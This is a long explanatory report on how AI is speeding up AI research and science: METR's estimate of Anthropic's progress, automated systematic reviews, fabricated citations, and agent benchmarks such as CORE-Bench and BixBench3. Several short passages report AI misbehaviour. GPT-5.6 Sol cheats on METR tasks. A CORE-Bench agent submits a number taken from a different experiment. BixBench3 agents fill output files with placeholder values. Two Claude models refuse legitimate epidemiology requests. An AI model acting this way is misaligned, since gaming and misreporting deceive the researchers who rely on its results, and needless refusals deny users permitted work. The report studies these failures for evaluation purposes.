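If the 26% is a share of human working time rather than of tasks, Claude leads 10.4 hours of work in a 40-hour week. If that work becomes five times faster, it takes about 2 hours and the whole week's work takes about 32, a speedup of 1 / (0.74 + 0.26/5), or 1.26. Even if the work that Claude leads took no time, the other 29.6 hours would remain, limiting the speedup to 1/0.74, or 1.35.

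But the rest of the work has changed too. Suppose that the 64% of work at level 3 becomes twice as fast, the 26% at level 4 becomes five times as fast, and the last 10% stays the same. A 40-hour week's work then takes just under 19 hours, a speedup of about 2.1. The level 3 work contributes more to this than the level 4 work, since it would give a speedup of 1.47 on its own, compared with 1.26 for level 4. The two speeds are invented, but the example shows why the share of work that Claude leads is a poor measure of how much faster the company works.

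Amdahl's law also assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work. When coding takes less time, researchers may write more code and try experiments they would once have skipped. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, uses a standard economic model that allows for this. In its simplest form, if coding took up a share β of a researcher's time and code output rises *M*-fold, research output is multiplied by *M* to the power β. With β at one half and *M* at 8, a researcher gets 2.83 times as much done.

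Kwa points out that if the other work were a strict bottleneck, code output could at most have doubled, so the eightfold rise is evidence against one. This argument holds only if the extra code was useful. AI-written code may be wordier, and Kwa shows that a plausible correction for this, combined with a smaller speedup on high-stakes code, lowers the estimate to between 1.84 and 2.08. Kwa's own central estimate is about 2.5. Others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion. The weakest assumption may be that researchers divide their time in the way that most helps research, since many of them simply enjoy coding with agents.

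Speeding up researchers speeds up overall progress by a smaller factor, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In one formula that Kwa discusses, the speed of progress is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times computing power to the power 0.45. With computing power unchanged, a 2.83-fold speedup for researchers makes overall progress 1.77 times as fast.

### METR's estimate of the speed of progress

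METR followed with an outside estimate in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the fullest account of the method. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company. They held around 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of its models.

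The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR estimates that since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, so the true uncertainty is wider than the interval. Overall, METR concludes that progress on well-specified tasks has roughly doubled in speed, but it would not be surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

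The 1.9 and the 1.35 are compatible because they describe different things. The 1.9 compares how fast finished models improve, whatever the reason. The 1.35 is a limit on how much time Anthropic's staff could save if Claude helped only with the work it leads. More chips or one good idea from a person could improve the models without changing Claude's share of the work. Claude could also lead more work without improving the models, if that work was not worth doing.

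The two can still be compared by calculating how much faster researchers must work to double the speed of progress. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) notes that models improve through both larger training runs and better methods. If only the methods improve faster, they must improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments, and if the two matter equally, labour must speed up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, raises this to about ten because good ideas become harder to find. The formula that Kwa discusses gives a lower figure of 3.5, and Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests about five.

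A tenfold speedup is hard to reconcile with the index. By Amdahl's law, 90% of the work would have to take no time, yet most of that 90% was at level 3 in August, where people still direct the AI closely. Even a 3.5-fold speedup would require the equivalent of 72% of the work to take no time, which is also a large share. Easier coding may have changed the mix of work enough to make up part of the difference. Otherwise, researchers have sped up by less than these figures, and something besides AI explains more of the acceleration.

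### Whether AI caused the acceleration

METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If this means 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. METR thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025, when the acceleration began. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training computing power doesn't explain the change. That leaves other possible explanations, such as better data or a new training method.

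The public can't check the reasoning behind the 80% because Anthropic redacted it. METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative for those conclusions, on the grounds that it "could accelerate other AI developers". Even full publication might not settle the question. According to METR, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were unsure how to combine it.

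METR cannot make the ideal comparison, because no company has the same chips, staff and ideas as Anthropic but no coding agents. When METR included models from all developers, the estimated acceleration fell to 1.4. This could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. The other developers are not a proper control group, since they use agents too.

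The blogger nostalgebraist suggests in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that Anthropic's models may instead have begun to improve faster in late 2025 because the company adopted large-scale training of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, later than OpenAI did. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, around the time the company introduced reasoning models, and coding agents were then too weak to be the cause. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* also reports that the best score on its index began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024.

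This objection is serious because it explains the timing without giving agents any role. A new training method should raise the pace of progress once, and the pace should then hold steady. If Claude's work is the main cause, the pace should keep rising as Claude takes on more. One year of scores is too little to distinguish these explanations, and outsiders have even less evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that with public models alone, one can still argue that Mythos was a single jump in an otherwise steady trend. Anthropic's unreleased models make that argument much harder to defend, but only METR and Anthropic have been able to examine them.

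The exact number matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at a doubling of progress plausibly due to AI, and an interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes values on both sides of it. Anthropic's public August risk report described the speedup from AI as significant but short of a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

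### Why long tasks are hard to measure

METR's estimate of Anthropic's progress mostly concerns tasks with clear answers. On November 20, Kinniment and colleagues published an update on public models that adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities kept improving exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that require judgment than at coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results agree with Anthropic's check on strong research moments, where the models' suggestions usually lost.

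Longer tasks are hard to add because METR needs to know how long each one takes a skilled person. Timing one person on a 160-hour task takes a month of their work, and people work at different speeds, so one timing is not enough. METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 in January 2026 (METR, 2026), and 31 of these take people eight hours or more. Only five take 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. If a model completes three of five tasks, its true success rate could be from about 15% to 95%.

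Time-horizon estimates are very imprecise. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR put Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra adds that the human times for long tasks are more often guesses than measurements.

Cheating makes time horizons even harder to measure. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some of METR's tasks, and its time horizon depends almost entirely on how METR counts those attempts. Metavert reports that the horizon is about 11 hours if METR counts them as failures, 71 hours if it excludes them, and more than 270 hours if it counts them as successes. METR did not consider any of these figures robust.

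## Searching, screening and citing the literature

Outsiders can repeat a systematic review, unlike most of the work behind OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures. A systematic review gathers all the research on one narrow question, such as whether continuing antidepressants after recovery prevents a relapse. The reviewers write down in advance where they will search and which studies they will accept, and afterwards publish the list of studies they included. An agent can follow the same rules, and anyone can compare its list with the reviewers' list.

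### The six steps

Most systems that automate reviews have less freedom than the coding agents described so far. A script usually fixes the order of the steps and calls a language model at each one.

| Step | What the agent receives | What it returns | How evaluators score it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | The question and access to databases such as PubMed | A list of possibly relevant records | Share of the known relevant studies on the list |
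| Screen titles and abstracts | A record and the eligibility rules | Include or exclude, often with a reason | Sensitivity and specificity (explained below) |
| Screen full texts | The whole article and stricter rules | Include or exclude | Sensitivity and specificity |
| Extract data | An included article and a form to fill in | Values, such as the number of patients in each group | Share of values that match an expert's |
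| Rate risk of bias | The article and a checklist for that type of study | A rating of how far flaws in the design could distort the result | Agreement with expert raters, corrected for chance |
| Synthesize | The included studies and their extracted values | A combined estimate and a conclusion | Match with the published review's conclusion |

Screening takes more than matching topics, because the eligibility rules typically name a population, a treatment, a comparison and an outcome. For example, a trial that gives antidepressants to people who are still depressed is on the right topic for the review above but has the wrong population.

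### What a screener loses

Sensitivity is the share of relevant studies that a screener keeps, and specificity is the share of irrelevant ones that the screener rejects. Suppose a search returns 5,000 abstracts, of which 100 are relevant. The table applies to this example the sensitivity and specificity that a study of a system called otto-SR reported for the system and for human researchers.

| | otto-SR (96.7% sensitivity, 97.9% specificity) | People (81.7% sensitivity, 98.1% specificity) |
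|---|---|---|
| Relevant, kept | 97 | 82 |
| Relevant, lost | 3 | 18 |
| Irrelevant, kept | 103 | 93 |
| Irrelevant, rejected | 4,797 | 4,807 |

The 103 irrelevant abstracts that otto-SR keeps do little harm, because reviewers discard those articles after reading them in full. But nobody rereads the 4,800 rejected abstracts, and the finished review lists only the studies it includes, so readers can't tell from the list that one is missing. Spot checks barely help, because a random sample of 100 rejected abstracts has about a 6% chance of containing any of the three lost studies. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, somebody would have to read about 3,000 abstracts, which is most of the reading that otto-SR was meant to save.

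Overall accuracy hides misses in screening, as it does in monitoring training runs. A screener that rejected all 5,000 abstracts would be right 98% of the time but miss every relevant paper.

A screener can also reach high sensitivity by keeping almost everything. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026) lists an evaluation in which the older GPT-3.5 Turbo reached 97.1% sensitivity with 37.7% specificity. At those rates, a screener would miss three relevant studies in the example but pass on about 3,050 irrelevant ones. On another review, GPT-4 had 80.6% sensitivity and 99.6% specificity, which would leave people very little to read but miss 19 relevant studies.

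### otto-SR and the Cochrane reviews

Christian Cao, a medical student at the University of Toronto, leads the otto-SR project. *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* compares otto-SR with graduate-level researchers at screening 32,357 records from five published reviews. A study counted as relevant if the original reviewers had accepted it after reading the full text. The human researchers missed nearly one in five of these studies, so human screening is not a reliable benchmark. The comparison also treats the original reviewers' decisions as correct, though they presumably made mistakes too.

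In data extraction, otto-SR got 93.1% of values right and people got 79.7%. The test covered 4,495 values from 495 studies, or about nine per study. If errors were independent, otto-SR would get every value right in about half of the studies, and people in about 13%. Errors probably cluster in badly reported studies, which would raise both shares. For risk of bias, where a score of 1 means perfect agreement, otto-SR scored 0.98 on the checklist for randomized trials, 0.95 on one for observational studies and 0.74 on one for diagnostic tests.

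otto-SR also reran and updated 12 reviews from one issue of Cochrane, the best-known publisher of systematic reviews in medicine, screening 146,276 records. It wrongly excluded a median of 0 studies per review, with an interquartile range of 0 to 0.25. With the usual way of calculating quartiles, that means it missed no eligible studies in nine reviews and at least one in each of the other three. It found 114 eligible studies where the original reviews had 64, though some of the extra studies may be newer than the original reviews. The new analyses made the result statistically significant in two reviews and removed significance in one.

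Two people reviewed every discrepancy, so the rerun is evidence only for delegation with careful checking. This check also can't reveal studies that both the original authors and otto-SR missed, because those cause no discrepancy. The published Cochrane reviews may also have been in the underlying models' training data, which would make a rerun easier than a new review.

The claims made for Otto-SR have narrowed since 2025. The first abstract, which Price (2025) reproduced in *Research Article (preprint)*, described a workflow "from initial search to analysis". The revised abstract claims validation for screening, extraction and risk of bias. According to UBC Wiki's *Otto-SR*, the tool was still unreleased in 2026, so other teams can't easily test it on their own reviews.

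### Lower scores in 2026

*Evaluating AI-based Scientific Knowledge Synthesis with Epidemiological Systematic Reviews* (2026) reports less encouraging results from AgentSLR, a test system that researchers at Oxford, Imperial College London and elsewhere built around reviews of pathogens such as Ebola and Lassa. Epidemiologists had already screened the 16,248 articles in the test. When an open model, gpt-oss-120b, screened first the abstracts and then the full texts, it kept 81% of the relevant articles. When people screened the abstracts and the model screened only the full texts, 92% remained.

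That comparison is biased in favor of the human reviewers, because their abstract decisions helped produce the reviews used as the correct answers, so they can't be counted as missing anything. Still, it shows that the model lost roughly an eighth of the relevant articles by judging them from their abstracts. Giving the model every full text from the start raised sensitivity to 89%, but took 2.3 times as long and raised the cost of converting PDFs to text from $37 to $303. It also let in more irrelevant articles for people to remove. These drawbacks seem acceptable for a review that will inform public health policy.

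Extraction was harder, and none of the five models averaged above 0.67 on a score from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missing and wrong values. Six epidemiologists inspected a sample of gpt-oss-120b's output. They found 77–83% of the filled-in fields accurate, but judged that only 40% of the transmission models it had flagged were relevant. The model often confused a paper's own findings with earlier results that the paper cited. The workflow took 20 hours per pathogen, compared with an estimated 385 hours of human work, and the experts said the output gave them a starting point they could correct. Two Claude models could not be tested because they refused the requests, probably due to safety filters that react to the vocabulary of infectious disease.

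*MetaSyn* (Xie, Su and colleagues, 2026) examines where in the process studies are lost. It collects 422 meta-analyses, which are reviews that combine results statistically, from the *Nature* family of journals, and tests systems on 86 of them. The best search method placed 91.7% of the known included studies among its top 200 results, but the final reports listed at most 51.2%.

Better search would not have closed that gap. When Xie and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 only the correct studies, its reports still listed just 48% of them. The instructions asked for a whole report in one pass, so the model may have picked a few good examples instead of assessing every study. But a system that screened candidates explicitly did no better, keeping 49% of the relevant studies it had found. GPT-5.4's screening accuracy in the ordinary one-pass test was 95%, for the reason given above.

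The reports also did poorly at synthesis, matching the direction of the published conclusion (positive, negative or mixed) in only 51–62% of cases. Another benchmark, *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, gave 25 models the studies behind 100 medical reviews and found that models trained to reason at length did not necessarily do better.

These results are hard to reconcile with otto-SR's 96.7%, but they are consistent with the wider literature. *TiAb Review Plugin* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 15 screening models with a pooled sensitivity of 81% (95% interval 62–92%), alongside single studies that report 96–100%. Some of the spread comes from the instructions. *PARIS* (2026) describes an evaluation of 18 language models in which the savings depended strongly on how the reviewers had worded the eligibility rules. A carefully tuned system can probably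 screen better than people on some reviews, but a team starting a new review can find out whether theirs is one of them only by screening a good part of the records by hand. Newer models may do better, but teams would still have to make this check.

### Retrieval and source quality in LABBench2

AgentSLR's trouble with extraction has a parallel in biology. *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) tested leading models on more than 1,900 research tasks, many of them about literature. Accuracy was 26 to 46 percentage points lower than on the 2024 version, which offered multiple-choice answers and often supplied the material needed.

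Web search helped a great deal when the answer was in the text of one paper, patent or clinical trial, but less when it was in a figure, a supplementary file or a specialized database. One set of tasks asks about figures and tables, giving the model the image alone, the whole paper, or nothing. Models read the images very well, but their accuracy fell when they had to find the figure or table in the paper, and fell further when they also had to find the paper. This is a serious weakness for systematic reviews, because the numbers that reviewers need are often in a table or a supplementary spreadsheet.

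LABBench2 also tests how well models judge the quality of sources, with 150 questions based on 100 systematic reviews. The model receives a research question and the identifier of a study, learns that a panel of experts rejected the study, and has to explain why. It gets no checklist, because real studies have flaws that no checklist covers. Laurent and colleagues argue that trustworthy agents need this skill, and they are surely right. But the model already knows that the study was rejected, while an agent screening 5,000 abstracts has to notice problems on its own, so even a high score would not show that it can do so.

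### How false references arise

Reviews and other papers depend on references, but a cited work may not exist or may not support the claim. A chatbot without a search tool produces references the same way it produces any other text, by predicting likely words. Each part of a reference looks right because it is likely, but nothing in the process ensures that the paper exists.

Agents that search before writing can avoid most invented references. Tay, who heads data services at Singapore Management University's library, describes a common design in which the software retrieves real records and labels them R1, R2 and so on. The model cites the labels, and a script then rejects any label that isn't on the list. Tay ran 100 references from two such tools, Consensus and Undermind, through a checker, which flagged seven, all of them real works with faulty details. Finding no invented references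 in a sample of 100 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, but earlier studies had similar results.

The script can't check whether R1 supports the sentence that cites it. The model may overstate the result or attach R1 to a claim from R2. The mistake the epidemiologists noticed in AgentSLR's output causes the same problem, because an agent that takes a number from a paper's introduction will credit that paper with someone else's finding. A social science project covered later in the report limits its agents to a pool of verified citations.

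Invented references can also slip in after a check. Maxim Topaz, who studies AI in medicine at Columbia University, used a chatbot to polish a commentary and checked all the references. A journal editor then questioned one of them, and Topaz's chatbot had inserted a paper that didn't exist. Topaz described this in an interview for a Chinese newspaper, *AI催生生物医学科研危机？* (林, 2026), and said the incident prompted a large audit of the medical literature.

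### How many get published

Topaz's team searched about 2.5 million biomedical papers and found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 of them. *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (Retraction Watch, 2026) reports that the share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025, and to one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. ThePrint quotes Topaz as saying that 98.4% of the flagged papers remain uncorrected.

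In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how many references matched no known title before language models became common, and treated the later increase as invented references. They estimated that there were 146,932 of these across four archives in 2025. Where a biology preprint contained such references, 85.3% of them remained in the journal version.

Both teams studied PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical papers, but their estimates differ widely. Zhao and colleagues estimated that 0.27% of references there were fabricated in August 2025. Topaz's audit found 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers in late 2025. At about 50 references per paper, that is roughly 0.01%, or 27 times lower. The main reason is probably that Topaz's team checked only references with a DOI or PubMed number, and an invented reference may well have neither. The higher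 figure could also include real works that the databases lack, if authors now cite more of them than they used to. The true rate is likely between the two estimates, and both teams found that the rate rose steeply.

Counts of invented references at AI conferences also disagree. According to *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026), the detection company GPTZero scanned 4,841 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, and its staff confirmed 100 invented references in 53 of them, about 1% of the papers. *Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) estimates that about one in twenty papers from the same conference has at least two likely invented references, but it also counts real titles with substantially wrong authors. GPTZero's figure is closer to a minimum, because its staff could confirm only references the software had flagged.

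Peer review was never a strong defence against citations to non-existent work. *GhostCite* (2026) surveyed 97 researchers, and 76.7% of the reviewers among them said they did not check references thoroughly. Conference organizers have begun to check references themselves. In 2026, the computational linguistics conference ACL examined the final versions of accepted papers and found citations to non-existent work in more than 100 of them.

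### What database checks catch

An automatic checker extracts the title, authors, year and identifier from each reference, looks them up in databases such as Crossref and OpenAlex, and flags poor matches. One of Russinovich and colleagues' scans cost about four cents a paper. In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) tested five checkers on 104 references that they had checked by hand, 33 of which were faulty.

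| Checker | Faulty references caught (of 33) | Real references wrongly flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

RefChecker's sensitivity was 97%, but its specificity was 49%. At those rates, checking 1,000 references, three of them fabricated, would produce about 500 false alarms. A researcher who has to examine some 500 flags to find those three will probably stop looking carefully well before the end. The test used few documents, and they were difficult, so results on an ordinary bibliography should be better.

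Many false alarms in citation checks come from reading PDFs, which can break a valid identifier across two lines. In *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, İlter (2026) found this when correcting his own earlier paper, which had reported that 17% of citations in 50 survey papers on language models led nowhere. When he read the references from the surveys' source files instead, he found that 13 of 9,012 (0.14%) were fabricated. Of the 939 citations the original audit had labelled as phantoms, he could trace 731 to references in the surveys, and none of those was fabricated.

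Nine of the 13 actual fabrications combined genuine details. Two of the nine had the correct identifier of a real paper but invented authors and an altered title, so looking up the identifier seemed to confirm them. An automatic comparison of authors caught only two of the nine, and İlter found the rest by reading the entries.

Invented references can also end up in databases. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of Google Scholar entries that match no real publication but already appear in the reference lists of other papers. Their method accepts a title if several papers consistently cite it, so it would accept an invented title that is cited often enough. Looking up a reference also can't catch the second kind of failure, where the paper is real but doesn't support the claim, an error that isn't visible in the finished paper.

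### Whether search was already opaque

Literature search was arguably automated and opaque long before language models. Google Scholar doesn't publish its ranking formula. *PARIS* mentions a decade-old review of text mining for study selection, as well as screening tools such as ASReview, which learn from a reviewer's decisions and move promising abstracts to the top of the list. If the reviewer stops reading when relevant abstracts stop appearing, the software has in effect excluded the rest. Human screening isn't transparent either, since a tired reviewer may reject an abstract without recording why.

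The usual reply is that older tools mostly chose the order in which people read papers, while an agent decides which papers to include. Reviewers can also publish a database query for others to rerun, but a company may change or withdraw the model behind an agent. The difference between a tool's decisions and a person's matters under PRISMA, the main reporting standard for systematic reviews, because authors should state how many records each excluded, according to *ReviewPilot* (2026).

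Human screening deserves less trust than it gets, as its sensitivity of 81.7% suggests. An agent could make screening more open by recording and publishing a reason for each of 4,800 rejections. But *Large language models for systematic reviews were reported to perform well* (2026), a cross-sectional study in the *Journal of Clinical Epidemiology*, found that the good results rarely came with safeguards that readers could verify. A fairer test would use reviews whose answers nobody has yet published. A presentation on the National Academies website describes such a study, which compares human-only, partly automated and fully automated work within Cochrane updates still in progress.

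## Rerunning and rebuilding published data analyses

A published data analysis, like a published review, gives evaluators an answer to compare with an agent's work. The difficulty of reaching that answer depends on how much of the original scientists' work the agent receives. *CORE-Bench* (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) supplies the code and data, and the agent has to get the code running. *BixBench3* (Koch, Wassie and colleagues, 2026) supplies raw data and instructions on method, and the agent has to build the analysis. *GeneBench-Pro* (Li and Ho, 2026) supplies data and a question, so the agent also has to choose the method and notice problems in the data.

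| Benchmark | What the agent receives | What the agent must do | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench | Code, data and a README file | Make the code run and report its results | 100% on a corrected version (June 2026) |
| BixBench3 | Raw data, a research objective and a method | Write and run the whole analysis | 0.523 out of 1 (October 2026) |
| GeneBench-Pro | Faulty data and a question | Choose the analysis, then carry it out | 31.5% (June 2026) |

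The benchmarks also differ in subject and grading, so the falling scores only roughly measure the effect of giving agents less help. All start from data already in files, so the agent doesn't have to read gels or instruments.

### Running the original code

Rerunning an analysis can be difficult because code that worked on its author's computer may need old software or refer to a folder that no longer exists. In some fields more than half of computational results fail to reproduce even with the original data and code, according to *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026).

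The hardest level of CORE-Bench contains 45 papers from computer science, social science and medicine. The agent installs the software, runs the code and answers questions about the results. In one task, it has to train a classifier and report how well it separates two groups. The program crashes because the path to the working folder is longer than Linux allows for one kind of connection. Several agents found the cause, changed a single setting and got the right number. One agent found the data folder empty because of broken links, searched the web for the paper's results and submitted a number from a different experiment. Another agent repaired the same broken links.

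The best agent solved about 20% of the tasks in 2024. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports that the record had reached 51% by October 2025. The benchmark's creators declared it solved that December, fifteen months after releasing it. Anthropic cites this rise as evidence that AI is acquiring a prerequisite for original research.

Much of the final jump came from the scaffold, the software that passes a model's commands to the computer and returns the results. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% with the benchmark creators' scaffold and 78% with Anthropic's Claude Code. The older Opus 4.1 did worse with Claude Code than with the creators' scaffold, so neither scaffold was better for every model. The 42% score was far below what Opus 4.5 could do, and testing any agent with only one scaffold risks a similar underestimate.

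Correcting the grading then raised the score from 78% to 95%. The grader had accepted any answer within a range calculated from three reference runs of each paper's code. If all three runs gave exactly the same number, the range had no width, so the grader rejected answers that differed only in the last decimal places. Nobody had noticed this problem while agents were failing most tasks because of their own mistakes.

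Other flaws made the benchmark too easy. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) read the agents' logs and found 15 tasks with errors and 20 that allowed shortcuts, such as copying the answer from a results file already in the folder. They corrected or removed these tasks and added new ones. On the resulting 39 tasks, the best agent scored 100% and several others scored 97%. On 19 further tasks, mostly from engineering and physics, two of 12 agents got everything right and the lowest score was 84%. Agents can therefore do this kind of work, and their high scores don't depend on the original flaws.

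In the logs, agents that found and fixed the cause of a failure succeeded 95% of the time, while agents that abandoned the original code and wrote their own succeeded 68% of the time. The gap was just as large on the 26 papers where both approaches occurred, which suggests that it doesn't arise from agents rewriting mainly on harder papers. A rewrite also doesn't test whether the original code works, which is part of the purpose of rerunning an analysis.

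The agents' stated confidence did not help in deciding which results to check. In repeated runs of five agents, 93% of the answers were right, but average stated confidence was 32%. The agents reported lower confidence when commands had failed during a run, but those failures were unrelated to whether the final answer was correct.

CORE-Bench includes only code that people had already managed to run and that takes less than 45 minutes, so an agent's failure there comes from the agent or its scaffold. If an agent fails on a paper whose code nobody is known to have run, the problem may be in the paper instead, and someone has to investigate to find the cause.

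Nadgir and colleagues came closer to that situation in a small randomized study of 20 papers, which they had not limited to papers known to be reproducible. Five of them made 25 attempts by hand and 25 with an agent. Working by hand took 2.11 times as long, and five of the manual attempts hit the three-hour limit, while none of the attempts with an agent did. The agent needed no help in 19 of its 25 runs (76%), but the study had no verified answers, so this figure doesn't measure how often the agent was correct. The participants also knew the study's purpose, and the speedup might be smaller for people with no stake in the result.

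### Building the analysis from raw data

Agents can rerun a paper's code cheaply. The *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard lists a total cost of $87 for Opus 4.5 with Claude Code, or about $2 per paper. Building an analysis from raw data costs far more, and agents are much less reliable at it.

BixBench3 comes from Edison Scientific, which develops its own research agents. Koch and colleagues designed the tasks to match how scientists delegate, with the scientist choosing the question and methods and the agent doing the rest. Each of the 20 tasks uses a published study with 7 to 241 gigabytes of raw data. For each task, the agent has up to 24 hours on a machine with 32 processors to produce 4 to 14 output files, for a total of 138 across all tasks. It can download software and reference genomes, but another language model blocks requests for the original paper or its processed data.

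One task is about *tcer-1*, a gene in the worm *C. elegans*. The agent receives sequencing data from normal worms and from two strains in which the gene is defective, with three samples of each. Half of the data comes from messenger RNA, which indicates how active each gene is, and half from small RNAs, some of which silence genes.

1. The agent uses a sample sheet to match each sequencing file to a strain.
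2. It trims unreliable stretches from the messenger RNA sequences, aligns the rest to the worm's genome and counts how many belong to each gene.
3. It adjusts the counts for differences in the amount of sequencing per sample, then compares each mutant strain with the normal worms.
4. It processes the small RNAs in a similar way, using a different program.
5. It lists the genes and small RNAs whose levels at least doubled or halved in both mutants, with an adjusted p-value below 0.05.
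6. It combines the two analyses to find genes whose small RNAs fell by more than half while their messenger RNA more than doubled, or the reverse.

These steps produce 14 data files. The agent also writes a methods report, which must disclose any substitution or failed command. The instructions name the program for each stage, often with its version number, and give the exact settings for trimming. A scientist who can write such instructions has already made most of the important decisions.

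A script compares each file with the published version. For the adjusted messenger RNA counts, it first checks whether the agent has the right genes in the rows and the right samples in the columns. The measure is F1, which is twice the number of matching entries divided by the total number of entries in the two lists. It then compares the values using Lin's concordance coefficient,

ρ = 2*s*<sub>xy</sub> / (*s*<sub>x</sub>² + *s*<sub>y</sub>² + (*x̄* − *ȳ*)²),

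where *x* stands for the published values and *y* for the agent's, *s*<sub>xy</sub> is their covariance, *s*<sub>x</sub>² and *s*<sub>y</sub>² are their variances, and *x̄* and *ȳ* are their means. If every count were twice as large as it should be, an ordinary correlation would still be perfect, but this coefficient would fall.

The script multiplies the row, column and value scores, and the file passes if the product is at least 0.80. A file that scores 0.97 for rows, 1 for columns and 0.95 for values gets 0.92 and passes. If the agent misnames two of the nine sample columns, the column score drops to 0.78 and the file fails with 0.72, although its values are unchanged. Claude Opus 5 lost points this way on three tasks, including *tcer-1*, because it did not follow the required formats. It ranked seventh overall but would have ranked second without those tasks. A colleague could correct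 a column name in a minute, but an automated next step might crash.

The pass mark is also debatable. Koch and colleagues set it at 0.80, the average score of the files that experts judged at least "mostly accurate" among 25 produced by one model. Unless all of those files scored exactly 0.80, some scored less, so the benchmark fails some files that experts would accept. It may also pass some they would reject. The pass rate is therefore a rough estimate of the share of usable files.

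### How far agents got with BixBench3

A task's score is the share of its files that pass, and a model's score is the average over the 20 tasks. Of the 13 models in the August 2026 paper, GPT-5.6 Sol did best with 0.48, and the weakest scored 0. Edison Scientific has since added Claude Fable 5.1 (0.515, September 21), GPT-6 Astra (0.492, September 21), Claude Opus 5.5 (0.502, September 30), and Gemini 4 Argon (0.523, October 16) to the leaderboard on its *BixBench3* (2026) page. A typical task has five files, so one more passing file raises a model's overall score by 0.01. Gemini 4 Argon's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol therefore amounts to about four files, too few to say much about which model is better.

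Across the 13 original models, files one step from the raw data passed 30% of the time, files two steps away 44%, and files three or more steps away 24%. The pass rate for one and two steps combined was 36%. Koch and colleagues suggest that early errors accumulate. That is plausible, but accumulation alone would make files at the second step do worse than those at the first. The kind of file probably matters too. An error that inflates every sample equally makes a table of counts wrong but largely cancels out when the agent compares strains. A tiny change can also alter a list of genes that at least doubled, by pushing a gene across the cutoff.

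Large datasets were a bigger obstacle. The average score was 0.36 on tasks with less than 100 gigabytes of raw data and 0.10 on tasks with more. When one step takes hours, a mistake can use up much of the time limit, so some of these failures might disappear with a faster machine or a longer deadline. Models did worst in neuroscience and cell biology, and with only 20 tasks, it is hard to separate the effect of dataset size from that of subject.

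The average attempt took 6.8 hours, processed 102 million tokens and cost $43 at list prices. The most expensive cost $525. Models that cost more to run didn't always score higher. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview averaged $129 per task and scored 0.25, while Kimi K3 averaged $15 and scored 0.47.

Many of the worst runs stopped early or kept repeating a command that had already failed, which a researcher would notice quickly. Some agents filled files with placeholder values instead of results, which is more dangerous because the files can look complete. Even a score near 0.5 is hard to use. About half of the files are good, but a researcher working with new data has no published version to check them against to find out which ones.

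### Choosing the analysis and noticing bad data

OpenAI released GeneBench-Pro on June 30, 2026. It has 129 problems in genetics and related fields, and the agent gets no instructions on method. Li and Ho simulated all the data, so they know what a correct analysis should find. They also checked that plausible but wrong analyses gave clearly different answers. Small differences in judgment, such as a slightly stricter quality cutoff, should still lead to an accepted answer. Each problem has 3 to 13 points where a reasonable-looking mistake changes the result.

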